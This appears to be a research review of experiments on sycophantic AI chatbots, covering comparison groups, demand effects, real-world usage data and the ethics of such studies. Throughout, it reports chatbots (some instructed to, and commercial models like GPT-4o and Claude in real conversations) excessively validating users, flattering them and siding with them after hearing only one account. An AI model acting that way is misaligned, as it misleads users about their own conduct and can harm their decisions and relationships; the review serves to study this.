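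Participants felt closer to the AI each day (by about 0.15 points per session) and came to find it more competent and useful. These increases were about the same whether or not the AI had information about the participants. Kirk and colleagues also varied memory and found no effect on how much people liked the chatbot. Memory alone therefore seems to add little to closeness or liking in the first weeks, which makes it less likely that Ibrahim and colleagues missed a large effect by resetting the conversation each time. But none of these studies tested memory together with strong validation, and Akbulut and colleagues warn that the two could reinforce each other if a chatbot used information about someone's outlook to tailor its agreement.

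After the first session, users of the personalized versions were less inclined to take the AI's advice than users of the version that had no information about them. The version with memory had no stored information yet, so the difference probably came from its instructions to personalize. Willingness to take advice then rose over the five days in every group.

By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the AI for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. In the result most relevant to validation, Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking humans fell among people whose AI had a memory or knew nothing about them. Comfort with asking friends and experts remained stable among people whose AI had the questionnaire profile.

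This resembles the shift toward the AI in the three-week experiment, although here the AI wasn't told to validate people. It may have been agreeable anyway, but the decline could also have nothing to do with AI. Five days of thinking about boundaries and strained relationships might make anyone warier of asking friends for help, and the study had no group that did this without a chatbot. The analysis also included only the people who finished all five sessions, about 90% of those who started, so it left out anyone who disliked the chatbot enough to quit.

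### Acting on advice weeks after one chat

Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 UK adults each talk with GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% answered further questions two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received suggestions from the chatbot.

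Participants reported this themselves, and some may have said yes to be agreeable. The high figure in the control group suggests that the question was easy to say yes to, or that many suggestions were easy to follow. Still, people also reported following more than 60% of the advice that an AI grader classed as high-stakes. A single chat can apparently influence what people do for at least a couple of weeks.

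Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies (−0.09 on a combined well-being score). By the follow-up, the difference had almost disappeared (−0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the study can't show whether doing so is better than not.

The researchers measured sycophancy only afterward, by having a language model grade the transcripts. They report no overall association between sycophancy and following advice, but the published estimate (0.30) lies outside its interval (−0.05 to 0.13), so at least one number must be a misprint. In a later exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them more. Luettgau and colleagues caution that some users may both elicit more flattery from a chatbot and be more willing to follow its advice.

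The study matters for validation because the consequences of an action can outlast the feeling that led to it. Someone who feels vindicated after a chat might end a friendship, and the friendship could still be over after the feeling has faded. A follow-up that measured only attitudes would show that the effect had faded but miss its main consequence.

### What a follow-up would need

The missing study would repeat the live chat about a real conflict, using validating, neutral and disapproving AIs, and follow up with participants two weeks and three months later. Researchers would ask how right participants now felt, whether they had spoken to the other person, and whether they had apologized. With participants' permission, researchers could also ask the other person, who could better judge whether they had received an apology.

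Such a study would have to be large. In the original experiment, willingness to repair the conflict differed by about 0.26 standard deviations between the validation and disapproval groups. If half of that difference remained after two weeks, researchers would need roughly 930 people per group at the follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 400 per group in the original. A comparison with neutral AI might require even more. Retention should not be an obstacle, since 86.5% of Kirk and colleagues' single-session participants returned after a month.

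## How much does the answer depend on the comparison group?

Whether an experiment finds harm can depend on the comparison group. In Conlon and Schwardmann's paid-choice experiment, people with opposite leanings ended up clearly further apart after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the default-style one, but no further apart than people who had no chat. For personal conflicts, the only evidence that validation makes people less willing to make amends comes from comparing it with a disapproving AI, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from validation and how much from criticism.

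### What each comparison measures

Experiments on validation have used four main kinds of comparison group:

- A disapproving AI criticizes the user, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of approval and criticism.
- A neutral AI takes no side. The difference comes from affirmation, provided that nothing else about the replies changed.
- With a default model, the difference shows what happens when a developer adds validation to the amount users already get.
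- With no AI, participants decide on their own. The difference includes everything a chat provides, such as information and extra time to think.

The table shows which of these the main studies compared with a validating AI.

| Study | Disapproving or challenging AI | Neutral or balanced AI | Default model | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, conflicts | yes | – | – | – |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | yes | yes | – | yes |
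| Rathje and colleagues, gun control | yes | – | yes | chat about pets |
| Batista and Griffiths, number puzzle | yes | random examples | yes | – |
| Naveed and Fain, policy opinions | – | "objective" version | yes | – |
| Sun and Wang, self-driving cars | – | yes | – | – |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, paid choices | – | – | yes | yes |

No study in the table used all four comparison groups. Summaries for the public can also blur the differences between them. For example, PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* describes the disapproving reply in the vignette experiments as "a neutral response that challenged their behavior." A reader would reasonably conclude that validation had worse effects than a neutral reply, but those experiments did not test that comparison.

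### An invented example

Suppose an experiment measures repair intention on a 7-point scale, and the average is 5.3 after a chat with a disapproving AI, 4.8 after a chat with a validating AI, and 4.8 with no AI.

- Compared with the disapproving AI, validation lowers repair intention by half a point (4.8 − 5.3 = −0.5).
- Compared with no AI, validation makes no difference (4.8 − 4.8 = 0).

These results suggest that criticism made people more willing to make amends and that validation didn't change their willingness. But a study without the third group could report only the half-point gap between the other two, and readers would probably attribute that gap to validation.

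If the group with no AI had averaged 5.3 instead, validation would account for the whole gap between the two chatbots. If it had averaged 5.05, validation would account for half. The actual gap in Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment was 0.49 points, which is compatible with any of these possibilities. Both chatbots could also have moved people in the same direction by different amounts.

Measuring repair intention before and after the chat would show which group had changed. It would not fully replace a group with no AI, because people may see a quarrel differently just from describing it. Some might also stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

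### Two comparisons in the paid-choice experiment

Conlon and Schwardmann's results show the same problem with real data. Without a chat, the choices of people with opposite leanings were 1.03 standard deviations (SD) apart. The default-style chatbot reduced that gap by 0.216 SD, to about 0.81. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced it by 0.033 SD, to about 1.00, which is not significantly different from having no chat. The effect of the extra validation is the difference between the two changes:

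*−0.033 − (−0.216) = +0.183 SD.*

If the researchers had tested only the two chatbots, they would have found that extra validation widened the gap by about 23% (0.183 ÷ 0.81). Comparing only the more sycophantic chatbot with no chat would have shown no clear effect on choices. Testing all three groups showed that the default-style chatbot narrowed the gap and that the extra validation canceled about 85% of that narrowing (0.183 ÷ 0.216).

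Another possible problem is that every participant used both chatbots, so the default-style one might have seemed critical only to people who had already used the more flattering one. If so, its effect should have grown over the ten tasks, as more people had used both. The default-style chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.179 SD in the first five tasks and 0.236 SD in the last five, but this difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.36). Since the narrowing was already significant in the first half, the contrast between chatbots is unlikely to be the main cause.

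### Why a neutral AI is hard to build

Cheng and colleagues write that they left out a neutral group because people often interpreted "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Suppose a user writes, "I've decided to skip my cousin's wedding. How should I tell her?" If a chatbot drafts a polite message without questioning the decision, the user may take that as agreement, even though the chatbot didn't praise the decision.

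An ordinary chatbot is a poor substitute for a neutral one. In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversation histories from the live chat and had each model write the next reply. Both models endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the validating chatbot's than to the disapproving chatbot's. The histories contained replies from the experimental chatbots, which may have influenced the models' answers. Still, the result suggests that comparing a validating chatbot with a default one would have shown little difference in this setting, because both would have validated users.

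Ibrahim and colleagues expected GPT-4o to favor the user even without being told to, so they added a second pass to remove affirming language from their neutral AI's replies. They checked the result with tests before the study, a language model's ratings of sample conversations, and participants' ratings of how much the AI had validated or challenged them.

This method can delete "that makes sense," but it may not remove approval that the reply only implies. For example, the second pass would leave a draft message to the cousin almost unchanged. If some approval remained, the neutral and validating conversations were more alike than the researchers intended, and the study would tend to underestimate the effect of validation. This is another reason to be cautious about the finding that validation did not increase blame or reduce perspective-taking after one conversation.

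Other studies use "neutral" or similar labels for different behavior. Sun and Wang's balanced chatbot presented benefits and risks, while the neutral AI in Ryu and colleagues' study of moral dilemmas also asked people whether they had considered both sides. Naveed and Fain's objective version could tell users they were wrong. Each is a reasonable alternative to validation, but the last two also encouraged people to reconsider, so any difference in outcomes from a validating AI could come partly from that encouragement.

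A neutral reply can also be unfair. In the vignette about a man who announced a pregnancy soon after a relative's miscarriage, forum users blamed him. A reply that gave equal weight to both sides would favor him more than they did.

### Do warmth and information change too?

A comparison isolates validation only if the replies are otherwise alike. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their AIs the same instructions on tone, but removing affirming language probably also removed some warmth. In their single-chat study, the validating AI scored higher for emotional support but not for advice. The lower social satisfaction after three weeks could therefore come from getting more sympathy from an AI rather than from having it approve of one's views. An AI that expressed sympathy without endorsing the user's actions would help separate these explanations.

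Warmth is less of a problem in the live chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, because both chatbots had instructions to be polite and empathic. The larger concern is that the disapproving chatbot discussed the other person's perspective much more often. Its users may have become more willing to apologize because they learned why the other person was hurt, not simply because the chatbot disapproved.

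Information also changed in the paid-choice experiment. The published regression results make it possible to calculate how often each chatbot raised a typical argument from the researchers' list:

| Chatbot | Arguments for the user's leaning | Arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| Default-style | 40% | 26% |
| More sycophantic | 45% | 15% |

The instruction to build confidence added few supporting arguments but removed about two-fifths of the opposing ones. Much of the 0.18 SD difference may therefore come from people seeing fewer counterarguments.

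Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company considering the more sycophantic version needs to know the effect of everything that would change, including the loss of counterarguments. A psychologist studying the effect of affirmation alone needs to keep the arguments the same. Rathje and colleagues partly did this in their third political experiment, which tested validation with and without facts. They found that one-sided facts had a larger effect on extremity than validation did.

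### Varying the amount of validation

Instead of comparing validation with a single alternative, researchers can vary how much of it people receive. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, describe a scale for doing this:

| Level | Response to the user's view | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Questions or criticizes it | Corrective and challenging |
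| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes it | Restrained and impersonal |
| Affirmative | Supports it within limits | Polite and mildly warm |
| Sycophantic | Takes the user's side | Strongly approving |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Endorses it completely | Effusive and flattering |

Yu and Rau gave these definitions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which helped them write conflict scenarios and a reply at each level. Three experts in human-computer interaction then checked that the levels were distinguishable. In the main study, 501 people rated replies about personal conflicts and 502 rated replies about conflicts at work. The published statistics are consistent with each person rating ten replies.

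Participants rated each reply on six statements, such as whether the AI "over-validated my perspective." Average scores rose across the levels as intended, with an especially large increase between affirmative and sycophantic. Critical replies scored lowest, which fits the observation by Cheng and colleagues that people can see approval in a neutral reply. However, one of the six statements measured only whether the reply matched the user's point of view.

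Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or affirmative replies and fell at the two sycophantic levels. Validation would therefore appear to increase trust in a study that compared critical with affirmative replies, but to reduce it in one that compared affirmative with hyper-sycophantic replies. Perceived warmth also generally peaked at the affirmative level, but in personal relationship conflicts it rose again for hyper-sycophantic replies. People may accept extravagant support more readily when they feel hurt than when they disagree about a work decision.

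The scale is a limited measure of how much validation people receive. The tone changes along with the stance, so a fall in trust could be a reaction to gushing language rather than to agreement. The steps are also unequal, so moving up one level does not add a fixed amount of validation. Participants read prepared replies to other people's conflicts, and anyone who saw several levels could easily notice the contrast. Yu and Rau did not measure willingness to apologize or any decision. Their levels would be more informative in a live chat that kept tone constant, where each participant saw only one level and then rated their willingness to repair a conflict of their own.

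### Which comparison suits which decision

Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot about a quarrel needs to know how it compares with what they would otherwise do. If they would think about it alone, the appropriate comparison is a group with no AI. If they would ask a friend, the study should include human advice, as Maier and colleagues' donation experiment did. In the invented example, the validating AI leaves people no worse off than thinking alone, but half a point worse off than talking to a friend who is as critical and persuasive as the disapproving AI.

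The choice of comparison group also matters when comparing AI replies with human ones. Cheng and colleagues write in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, their response to a critic, that no single human standard is ideal because people use AI in several roles, such as adviser, editor and neutral outsider. People expect different amounts of agreement from each.

A developer deciding which version to release should compare the new version with the current one. Conlon and Schwardmann's 0.18 SD difference comes from this kind of comparison. A chatbot that condemns every user is a less useful comparison for this decision because it is not a realistic product. But the result for one default model may not apply to another. When Yu and Rau had language models rate replies from ten current models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest for sycophancy, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8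 averaged above 4.3 on the 7-point scale. The same instruction could change the replies of two of these models quite differently.

To find out whether affirmation itself matters, researchers need a neutral AI that matches the validating one in warmth and information. The three-week experiment comes closest for personal advice, though it may not have matched warmth and information fully. A disapproving AI is more useful for first testing whether the AI's stance can influence people at all, because the strong contrast lets a study detect an effect with fewer participants. Cheng and colleagues have already shown that the AI's stance can influence repair intention.

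The next step would be to compare a validating AI with all four alternatives in one experiment on real conflicts. Detecting half of the original live-chat effect would take about 930 people in each of the five groups, or roughly 4,650 in total.

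## Would people respond the same way outside the study?

Participants who answer to please the researchers probably don't explain the main effects of validation, but they could account for part of the smaller ones. The size of the effects in ordinary life is harder to judge. Most of the experiments had paid online volunteers talk briefly with a chatbot instructed to validate them, then rate their views or intentions. Those chatbots seem to have sided with users at least as often as commercial models of the time did. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found excessive validation in 9% of real conversations where people asked for guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships.

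### How participants could guess the purpose

Demand effects depend on participants guessing what the researchers hope to find, and the vignette experiments by Cheng and colleagues make that fairly easy. A participant reads a reply saying it was natural to share the news of a pregnancy, and soon afterward rates how right or wrong it was to share it. Many people would suspect the study is about whether the reply changes the rating. Because they are answering for an imagined user, they have no memory of the event and no relationship to protect, so they lose nothing by giving the rating they think the researchers want.

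A participant may repeat the chatbot's verdict because they think the researchers expect it (a demand effect), because they find the reply convincing, as they might at home, or because they are trying to answer as the person in the story would. The ratings look the same in each case, so researchers need other ways to tell these reasons apart.

Participants in the live chat had their own view of the quarrel and would have had to set it aside to please the researchers. In the paid-choice experiment, someone who gave away an extra dollar to please the researchers could actually lose that dollar. The purpose of that experiment was also harder to guess, because Conlon and Schwardmann told participants that chatbots might differ in conversational style, but not that the difference was in sycophancy.

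Participants who did work out the topic would probably have predicted the wrong result, as 82% of the surveyed experts did. If these participants had tried to confirm their prediction, people with opposite leanings would have moved further apart. They moved closer together with the default-style chatbot, so a demand effect is unlikely to explain the result.

### Ways to prevent or measure demand effects

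The simplest safeguard is blinding, or not telling participants the hypothesis or which group they are in. In the vignette experiments, each participant saw only one reply and did not know that the forum had blamed the person they were imagining. Online studies also avoid using research assistants, whose tone or manner can reveal what they expect.

Researchers can also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. Mummolo and Peterson (2018) did this in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, using a list of six or seven possible hypotheses. About a third of participants who had received no hint picked the right one. But a correct guess doesn't show that someone acted on it. Outcomes that require a skill give better protection. A participant in the number puzzle can claim to be confident just to be helpful, but can't find the hidden rule that way.

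In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately created experimenter demand, the pressure to do what researchers seem to want, and measured how much it changed people's behavior. In a dictator game, they told some participants that they expected them to give more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. If any hidden pressure in the ordinary game is weaker than the pressure from these statements, the average amount people would give without pressure lies between the two groups' averages.

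The same method can set limits on the difference between two treatments. Suppose researchers repeated the live chat and told participants to expect either more or less willingness to repair the conflict. These averages are invented:

| Chatbot | Told to expect less willingness | Told to expect more willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Validating | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Disapproving | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The smallest plausible effect of the chatbot's stance subtracts the highest validated average from the lowest disapproved one, a drop of 0.3 points (4.8 − 4.5). The largest is a drop of 0.7 points (5.0 − 4.3). Both are drops, so demand could change the size of the effect but not its direction. A full analysis would also allow for sampling error.

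### How large demand effects are

De Quidt and colleagues tested 11 tasks in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants. The researchers told some participants that they expected "more" and others that they expected "less." The average gap between the two groups was 0.13 standard deviations (SD), ranging from nearly zero to 0.29 SD depending on the task. A direct request, beginning "You will do us a favor if you," produced an average gap of 0.6 SD. In a separate test of the direct request, about 65% of participants changed their choice in the requested direction, 30% did not change it and 5% did the opposite.

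When the researchers randomly assigned people to make either real or hypothetical choices, both groups responded to demand about equally, so payment gave little protection. The stakes were low, as in the paid-choice experiment, and larger sums might make a difference. In one effort task, however, the direct request affected people about 3.5 times as much when their effort earned nothing as when it was paid. For the paid-choice experiment, the unclear hypothesis and the tasks with correct answers are probably better safeguards than the money.

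Mummolo and Peterson found even less sign that participants change their answers to fit what they think researchers want. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants, and telling some of them the hypothesis did not make the results more favorable to it. They also offered some participants 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on the online job site Mechanical Turk, the bonus raised one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5, but it made no detectable difference among members of a commercial survey panel.

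They also estimated how much guessing an experiment's purpose could have inflated the effect in the worst case. People who had correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment showed a 6-point larger effect in the next, although the difference was not significant. These people made up 38% of the sample, so they could have added 2 to 3 percentage points to the overall effect (0.38 × 6 ≈ 2.3).

Many participants could not identify the hypothesis even after reading it. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) raises the possibility that demand effects seemed absent because participants weren't paying much attention. If so, the finding is less reassuring for the live chat, where participants had just spent eight rounds discussing their own quarrel and were probably paying attention.

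Newer evidence is mostly reassuring but not uniform:

- Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, told some of their 2,254 participants the hypothesis. This changed what people believed the study was about, but not their behavior, judgments or attitudes. One of the three experiments used a vignette about a moral dilemma, which is close to the conflict vignettes.
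- *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies. Explicit cues moved answers toward the hypothesis by an average of 0.21 SD (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), with wide variation between studies.
- Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, pushed the groups they were comparing in opposite directions. This did not erase or reverse real effects. The laboratory participants and two sets of online participants all responded very little.

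De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects.

### Could demand explain the effects of validation?

The table shows the size of several results on the same scale. The vignette figures are calculated from the published confidence intervals, assuming about 200 people in each group.

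| Result | Size (SD) |
|---|---|
| Vignettes: feeling in the right | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| Vignettes: repair intention | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Live chat: feeling in the right | 0.6 |
| Live chat: repair intention | 0.26 |
| Paid choices: narrowing of the gap with the default-style chatbot | 0.22 |
| Three weeks of use: satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 |

Suppose validated participants felt pressure to say they were right and criticized participants felt pressure to say they were wrong. If this pressure worked like the milder statements used by de Quidt and colleagues, it would create a difference of about 0.13 SD, which is a small part of the vignette effects but half of the live-chat effect on repair intention. Pressure at the meta-analysis average of 0.21 SD could explain most of the live-chat effect. Pressure as strong as a direct request could explain even more, but a study that hides its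 hypothesis should put much less pressure on participants. These comparisons are rough because the figures come from other kinds of tasks.

The warning-label experiment provides some indirect evidence on whether participants responded the way they thought the researchers wanted. The stronger label warned of harm to relationships, which made the researchers' concern nearly explicit, yet people's willingness to repair their conflicts hardly changed. This isn't a clean test, because some participants may have tried to show that they could resist the chatbot while others tried to confirm that it was harmful.

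Demand effects also seem unlikely to explain the lower social satisfaction in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues. Participants would have had to guess that an agreeable AI was supposed to make them less satisfied with their friends, which is harder when each person uses only one style of AI. Demand effects could more easily influence their ratings of how well the AI understood them.

### Safeguards in the validation studies

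The next table shows how many chatbot styles each participant used, because people who see several can more easily work out what the researchers are varying. It also lists the outcome that participants would find hardest to change just to please the researchers.

| Study | Styles per participant | Outcome hardest to change |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, vignettes | one | letter to the other person |
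| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | one | ratings only |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | one | reported time with others |
| Rathje and colleagues, political opinions | one | ratings only |
| Batista and Griffiths, number puzzle | one | finding the rule |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, paid choices | two | accuracy on paid tasks |
| Bo and colleagues, debugging | two | performance of the repaired program |
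| Ryu and colleagues, moral dilemmas | three | ratings and changes of choice |

In the debugging study, the researchers came close to asking participants about its purpose. Most of the students did not notice the difference in sycophancy, so they could not have been acting on a guess about it. In the three-week study, participants rated how validating their AI had been at the end, when the question was less likely to give away the purpose. Their ratings confirm that the chatbots came across as intended, but don't measure whether participants guessed the purpose and changed their behavior to fit it.

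The political experiments asked people for their opinions both before and after the chat, which may suggest to them that the study is about changing minds. The control group also answered twice, but they talked about pets and had no reason to think the chat should change their views on gun control. According to *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, the usual claim that asking twice does little harm is based on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

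### Who takes part

Even without demand effects, an experiment may not reflect ordinary life. Cheng and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United States, whose average age was 38, and caution that the results may differ in cultures with other social norms. Participants in the paid-choice experiment averaged 43 years old, compared with 48 for US adults. About 59% had a college degree, compared with 34% of US adults.

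The three-week study matched its sample to the census, but people who sign up for paid studies may still be more comfortable than others describing their problems to a computer. Random assignment also gives a chatbot to people who would never have asked one for advice, while ordinary users choose when to ask.

In the paid-choice experiment, about two-thirds of participants used AI at least weekly, and the default-style chatbot narrowed the gap between their choices more than it did for less frequent users (*p* = 0.02). The researchers also asked before each task whether participants wanted a chatbot's help. The gap did not widen more in tasks where they wanted help, and if anything it narrowed more. Neither result suggests that the experiment missed harm among the people most likely to ask a chatbot, at least for decisions like these, but someone who turns to a chatbot after a breakup could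 respond quite differently.

### Inattention and answers written by AI

More representative samples can be less attentive. In their work on demand, de Quidt and colleagues found that about 10% of Mechanical Turk workers failed an attention check, compared with about 65% of people on a representative online panel. People who don't read the chatbot's replies can't respond to them, so inattention tends to make real effects look smaller. Conlon and Schwardmann removed participants who failed too many attention and comprehension questions, 13.6% of those who began their experiment.

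Checks like these work less well against AI, which can read the instructions carefully and answer comprehension questions correctly. Participants who use their own chatbots during a study could distort the results in several ways:

- Someone in a group with no chatbot might consult one anyway. The groups would then be more alike, and the study would underestimate the effect of the chat.
- An AI might fill in the ratings without taking the conversation into account. If a fifth of the answers came from such an AI, a true difference of 0.33 SD would appear as about 0.26.
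- An AI might infer the hypothesis from the questions and give the answers it predicts, which would exaggerate the effect.

The live chat may be somewhat harder to fake than a questionnaire because participants have to give details of a personal conflict over eight rounds, though an AI could invent those too. Recording whether participants paste in their messages or leave the survey page while answering would catch some of the faked chats.

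### What people discuss

The vignettes in which GPT-4o sided with someone the forum had blamed are a sensible way to study undeserved validation, but they provide little evidence of how often people encounter it. Participants in the live chat discussed real conflicts, but these were in the past. A chatbot's reply could matter more to someone still deciding whether to send an angry message, though that person may also be too upset for a few polite sentences to influence them much.

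To study ordinary use, Anthropic researchers sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. An automated classifier labeled about 6% of these as requests for personal guidance, meaning that someone asked what they should do in their own life. Of those requests, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

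Another classifier checked for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. The rate was highest for spirituality, at 38%, but relationships produced the most cases, with 12% of guidance conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 ÷ 0.09). In one common pattern, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. The validating chatbot in the live chat experiment did something similar, so that experiment studied a behavior that occurs in real conversations and is fairly common when people ask about relationships.

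The classifier behind the 25% rate counted only excessive agreement, so Claude may still have agreed with the user in some of the other 75% of conversations. The live-chat chatbot, by contrast, approved of everyone, including people who deserved it. The study also covers only one company's users, and another Claude model did the grading, though the researchers checked a small subset by hand.

In real conversations, users also influence how much validation they get. They disputed Claude's replies in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. The people who receive the most validation may therefore be those who insist on it and were already sure of themselves. An experiment that validates everyone from the first message measures the effect on average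 participants, which could be larger or smaller than the effect on these users.

### How closely the chatbots resemble real products

Cheng and colleagues' validating chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, which is good evidence that the amount of validation was realistic for the time. But it may have validated different people. A commercial model may support most users and question those who have clearly behaved badly, while the experimental chatbot was instructed to support everyone.

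Conlon and Schwardmann made a broader comparison. They took the 60 ready-made opening messages from their experiment, one for each leaning in each of the 30 tasks, and sent them to 54 other models from eight companies. A language model then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each first reply:

- All 54 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments.
- About 65% of them were less one-sided than the default-style chatbot.
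- All of them were less one-sided than the more sycophantic chatbot.
- Models released since 2024 showed no significant trend toward more one-sided replies (*p* = 0.136). Even if the slight upward trend were real, it would take about ten years to reach the level of the more sycophantic chatbot.

The default-style chatbot was therefore a reasonable stand-in for real products in these tasks, and the more sycophantic one was an exaggeration. The comparison is limited because all the models received the experiment's instructions to be friendly and brief, which may have made them more alike than the products people use. The researchers also counted replies with no argument for either side, about a quarter of the total, as evenly balanced.

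First replies also leave out what happens when a user objects, which is when Claude was more likely to be sycophantic. In the experiment's own conversations, the default-style chatbot became slightly more one-sided after its first reply. It was 23 percentage points more likely to mention an argument in its first reply if the argument supported the user's side, and 29 points more likely over the whole conversation. The messages concerned choices such as taxes and investments, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the same models respond to a family quarrel.

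Most of the personal-advice experiments used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. Anthropic's study suggests that a developer can considerably change how sycophantic its models are from one version to the next. The company gave newer models part of a real conversation in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic, then graded how they continued it. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic had added training on this problem, but it cannot say how much that training contributed because other things changed too.

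In tests of later models, Isley and colleagues found little sign of sycophancy in the verdicts they tested, but Klem and Peters found frequent validation in the chatbots they tested. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an MIT project that will measure how sycophantic today's leading models are, then randomly vary sycophancy in economic decisions. The project separates answers that shift toward the user's beliefs from flattery and reassurance, which could show which of the two affects people more.

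A newer model may also respond differently to the same instruction. In the paid-choice experiment, telling the chatbot to build confidence changed the results more with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-4o. So even if a current model were as validating on average as the model in a study, the effect might be larger or smaller.

### Short conversations without memory

Conversations in the paid-choice experiment lasted about three minutes, with participants writing around 80 words and the chatbot about 160, over roughly nine messages. Most people ended the chat before the four-minute limit, so they probably did not feel rushed. But they knew that the half of participants with the most engaged and relevant conversations would earn a bonus, which gave them a reason to consider the chatbot's arguments more carefully than they might at home. Because the bonus applied to both chatbots, it is more likely to have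 affected the comparison with no chat than the comparison between the two chatbots.

In ordinary use, people can bring the same quarrel to a chatbot several times, add details and ask again if they dislike the answer. A chatbot with memory can also draw on what they wrote weeks earlier. The live chat, the paid-choice experiment and the three-week study did not include memory.

More context could increase or reduce validation. A chatbot that remembers a user's five complaints about a sister may treat the sixth as part of a pattern, even though it has never heard the sister's side. But context can also help a chatbot disagree. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Opus 4.7 said they did not, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

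### What people do afterward

Most of the experiments measured ratings or stated intentions, which can be sincere without predicting what someone does. People who say they are willing to apologize may find it harder face to face, and seeing that a friend is hurt may lead others to apologize after saying they were unwilling. The apology letters came closer to measuring behavior, but they had no real recipient.

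People's stated confidence can also poorly predict what they do, as it did with the more sycophantic chatbot in the paid-choice experiment. Participants in that experiment made real choices, but the sums were small and nobody had to face a friend or relative afterward.

Anthropic could see what Claude wrote in real conversations, but not whether it changed anyone's mind or whom the person would otherwise have asked. About 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals, which might weaken the effect of a validating reply. Anthropic suggests interviewing users after they receive guidance. Interviews could show what people did next, but without random assignment they could not show whether validation was the cause.

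## When is it acceptable to expose participants to harmful validation?

A short validating chat about a minor, past conflict is defensible if participants agree to take part without knowing every detail and learn afterward what instructions the chatbot had. Weeks of validation about decisions people are still making are harder to justify, because participants may act before researchers explain the study. Both designs assign people to validation that researchers expect will worsen their judgment, often about a real friend or relative. Telling participants this in advance could change the result, and telling them afterward may not undo the effect.

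### What an ethics board weighs

US universities generally have an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people before it begins. Two federal documents guide its work. The 1979 Belmont Report (Department of Health and Human Services [HHS], *Read the Belmont Report*) says researchers should respect people's choices, avoid harming them and distribute the burdens of research fairly. The Common Rule (HHS, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018) is the main federal regulation on such research.

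Much depends on whether a study involves more than "minimal risk." Under the Common Rule, a risk is minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR § 46.116* (2011) lets a board approve a consent form that leaves something out, or waive consent altogether, only if:

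- the research involves no more than minimal risk
- the change will not harm participants' rights or welfare
- the research could not practicably go ahead without it
- participants receive further information afterward, whenever appropriate.

The newer text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR § 46.117* (2020) adds a condition about data that could identify someone.

Some studies are exempt from most of the regulation. These include brief, harmless tasks that are unlikely to embarrass anyone or have a significant lasting effect, according to the text in Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*. One official example is dividing a small amount of cash with another person, which closely resembles the dictator game in Conlon and Schwardmann's paid-choice experiment. A chat that might discourage someone from apologizing to a real friend is harder to call harmless. Deception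 rules out the exemption unless participants agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them or keep them unaware of certain things, according to the text quoted in Merrimack College's *The Common Rule*.

The friend has not consented to the study. The Belmont Report includes risks to participants' families and to society, but under the Common Rule the friend is normally not a research subject unless the researchers obtain identifiable private information about them. A review board could therefore apply the Common Rule carefully and still overlook possible harm to the friend.

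Boards also need a specific reason to involve vulnerable people, who in a validation study might include people with delusions or in abusive relationships. For someone in an abusive relationship, the comparison group could be the more dangerous one, because the disapproving chatbot in the live chat had instructions to treat every user's actions as morally unacceptable.

The board then weighs the remaining risk against what researchers could learn from the study. Suppose half of the live-chat participants who talked to the disapproving chatbot later apologized. If the effect on intentions (−0.26 SD) carried over fully to actions, about 40% of the validated participants would apologize, or roughly 40 fewer people out of 400. The real harm was probably smaller, because some of those people may not have owed an apology and part of the gap may come from the disapproving chatbot's criticism rather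 than from validation.

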